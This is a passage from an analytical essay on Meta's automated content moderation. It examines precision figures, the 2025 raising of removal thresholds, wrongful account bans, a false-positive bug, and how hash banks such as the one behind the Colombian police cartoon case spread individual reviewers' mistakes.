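Meta's precision figures are better in one respect, because they come from an audit of removed posts, which includes mistakes that nobody appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Wrongful removals on Instagram therefore fell from as many as 13 in every 100 removals to about eight, while Facebook hardly improved. Both platforms' figures combine the work of people and software, so they can't show which of the two got better.

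### Meta raises its cut-offs

In January 2025 Meta stopped using software to scan for every kind of violation, focused the scans on severe ones such as terrorism and child exploitation, and required more confidence before removing a post. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that scanning for everything had caused "too many mistakes". Kaplan compared the software with what users should expect, not with the error rate of human reviewers. Meta also relaxed some of its rules, so it now allowed some posts that had been violations.

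Meta reported that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals even if its software is no better. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If it then removes half as many and the same share are wrong, its mistakes fall to 500. To cut mistakes by 75%, it would also have to lower that share from 10% to 5%.

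Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* covers Meta's first report after the change, which showed increases in both categories. Later in the year, Social Media Today found that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to leave harmful posts up than to remove harmless ones.

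The episode does not fit well with a simple version of the claim that developers stop at parity, because Meta kept changing its software long after adopting it. But it also illustrates the effect of measuring only part of safety. Meta introduced the precision figure to hold itself accountable for "continued improvement", and it can raise that figure by acting on fewer doubtful posts.

### Waves of mistaken bans

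Users' complaints about wrongful bans grew in 2026. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). One couple, who taught English to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts over alleged fraud and then lost their appeal.

The petition shows that many people are angry, but not how many bans were wrong or whether the new AI was responsible. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times had asked about. If so, those cases are evidence about the software that the language models are replacing. Meta gave no error rate for account bans, where a single mistake can put someone out of business.

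In another case, hackers took over the accounts of a woman who ran a Juneteenth group, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers had posted such material, a labeller would rightly mark its removal as correct, and the precision figure would not count the harm to her.

It is also unclear whether people or automated systems decide appeals. Meta says on its policy page that people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. But many users told the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, that even their appeals seemed automated, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Users can't see who made a decision, so their impressions aren't proof. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board said banned users should receive information about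 the role of automation, among other things.

During the autumn's election campaigns, Meta blamed its own systems for several account restrictions. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity and then, a day later, a security system that had detected an automated tool. In Brazil, it attributed restrictions on President Lula's accounts to technical errors, though prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate. An error rate gives the suspension of a presidential campaign's account in October the same weight as the suspension of an inactive account.

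The clearest admission of a mass failure is one sentence in Meta's March report. A bug caused false positives to rise by more than 100% for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta did not say how long the bug lasted or how many posts it affected. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* puts false positives in the previous quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms. If the usual rate was similar in the last quarter, the bug added at least that many for each day it lasted. A one-day bug would have raised the quarter's total by only about 1%.

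### One wrong entry in a shared list

Platforms also spread reviewers' mistakes by storing their decisions and applying them to new uploads. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, the platform can save a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, in a database. Software then compares every new upload with the stored hashes and removes the matches, including slightly altered copies. Meta calls its databases Media Matching Service banks. Companies also share some hashes with each other, notably through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members decide for themselves what to do about a match.

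The Verge (2022) reported that one of Meta's banks of banned images included a political cartoon of Colombian police beating a man, so software removed the cartoon whenever anyone posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board concluded that such banks "can amplify the impact of incorrect decisions by individual human reviewers".

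A bank that repeats reviewers' decisions can be exactly at parity with them and still remove every copy of a harmless post. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of harmless political cartoons, and users post each of 100 cartoons 1,000 times. If a reviewer looks at every copy, each cartoon loses about 100 copies and remains easy to find. If a reviewer looks at each cartoon once and the bank repeats the decision, the total number of wrongly removed posts is still 10,000, but ten cartoons disappear completely and the other 90 are untouched.

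The Colombian cartoon was in Meta's own image bank, so it isn't evidence that errors have spread between companies. The failure began with a person's decision, not a parity target. Deleting the cartoon's entry would have stopped the removals for everyone, and Meta had ample reason to do so after more than 200 successful appeals. A rule that automatically sent an entry back for review after, say, five successful appeals would have caught the error much sooner while missing almost no additional harmful images.
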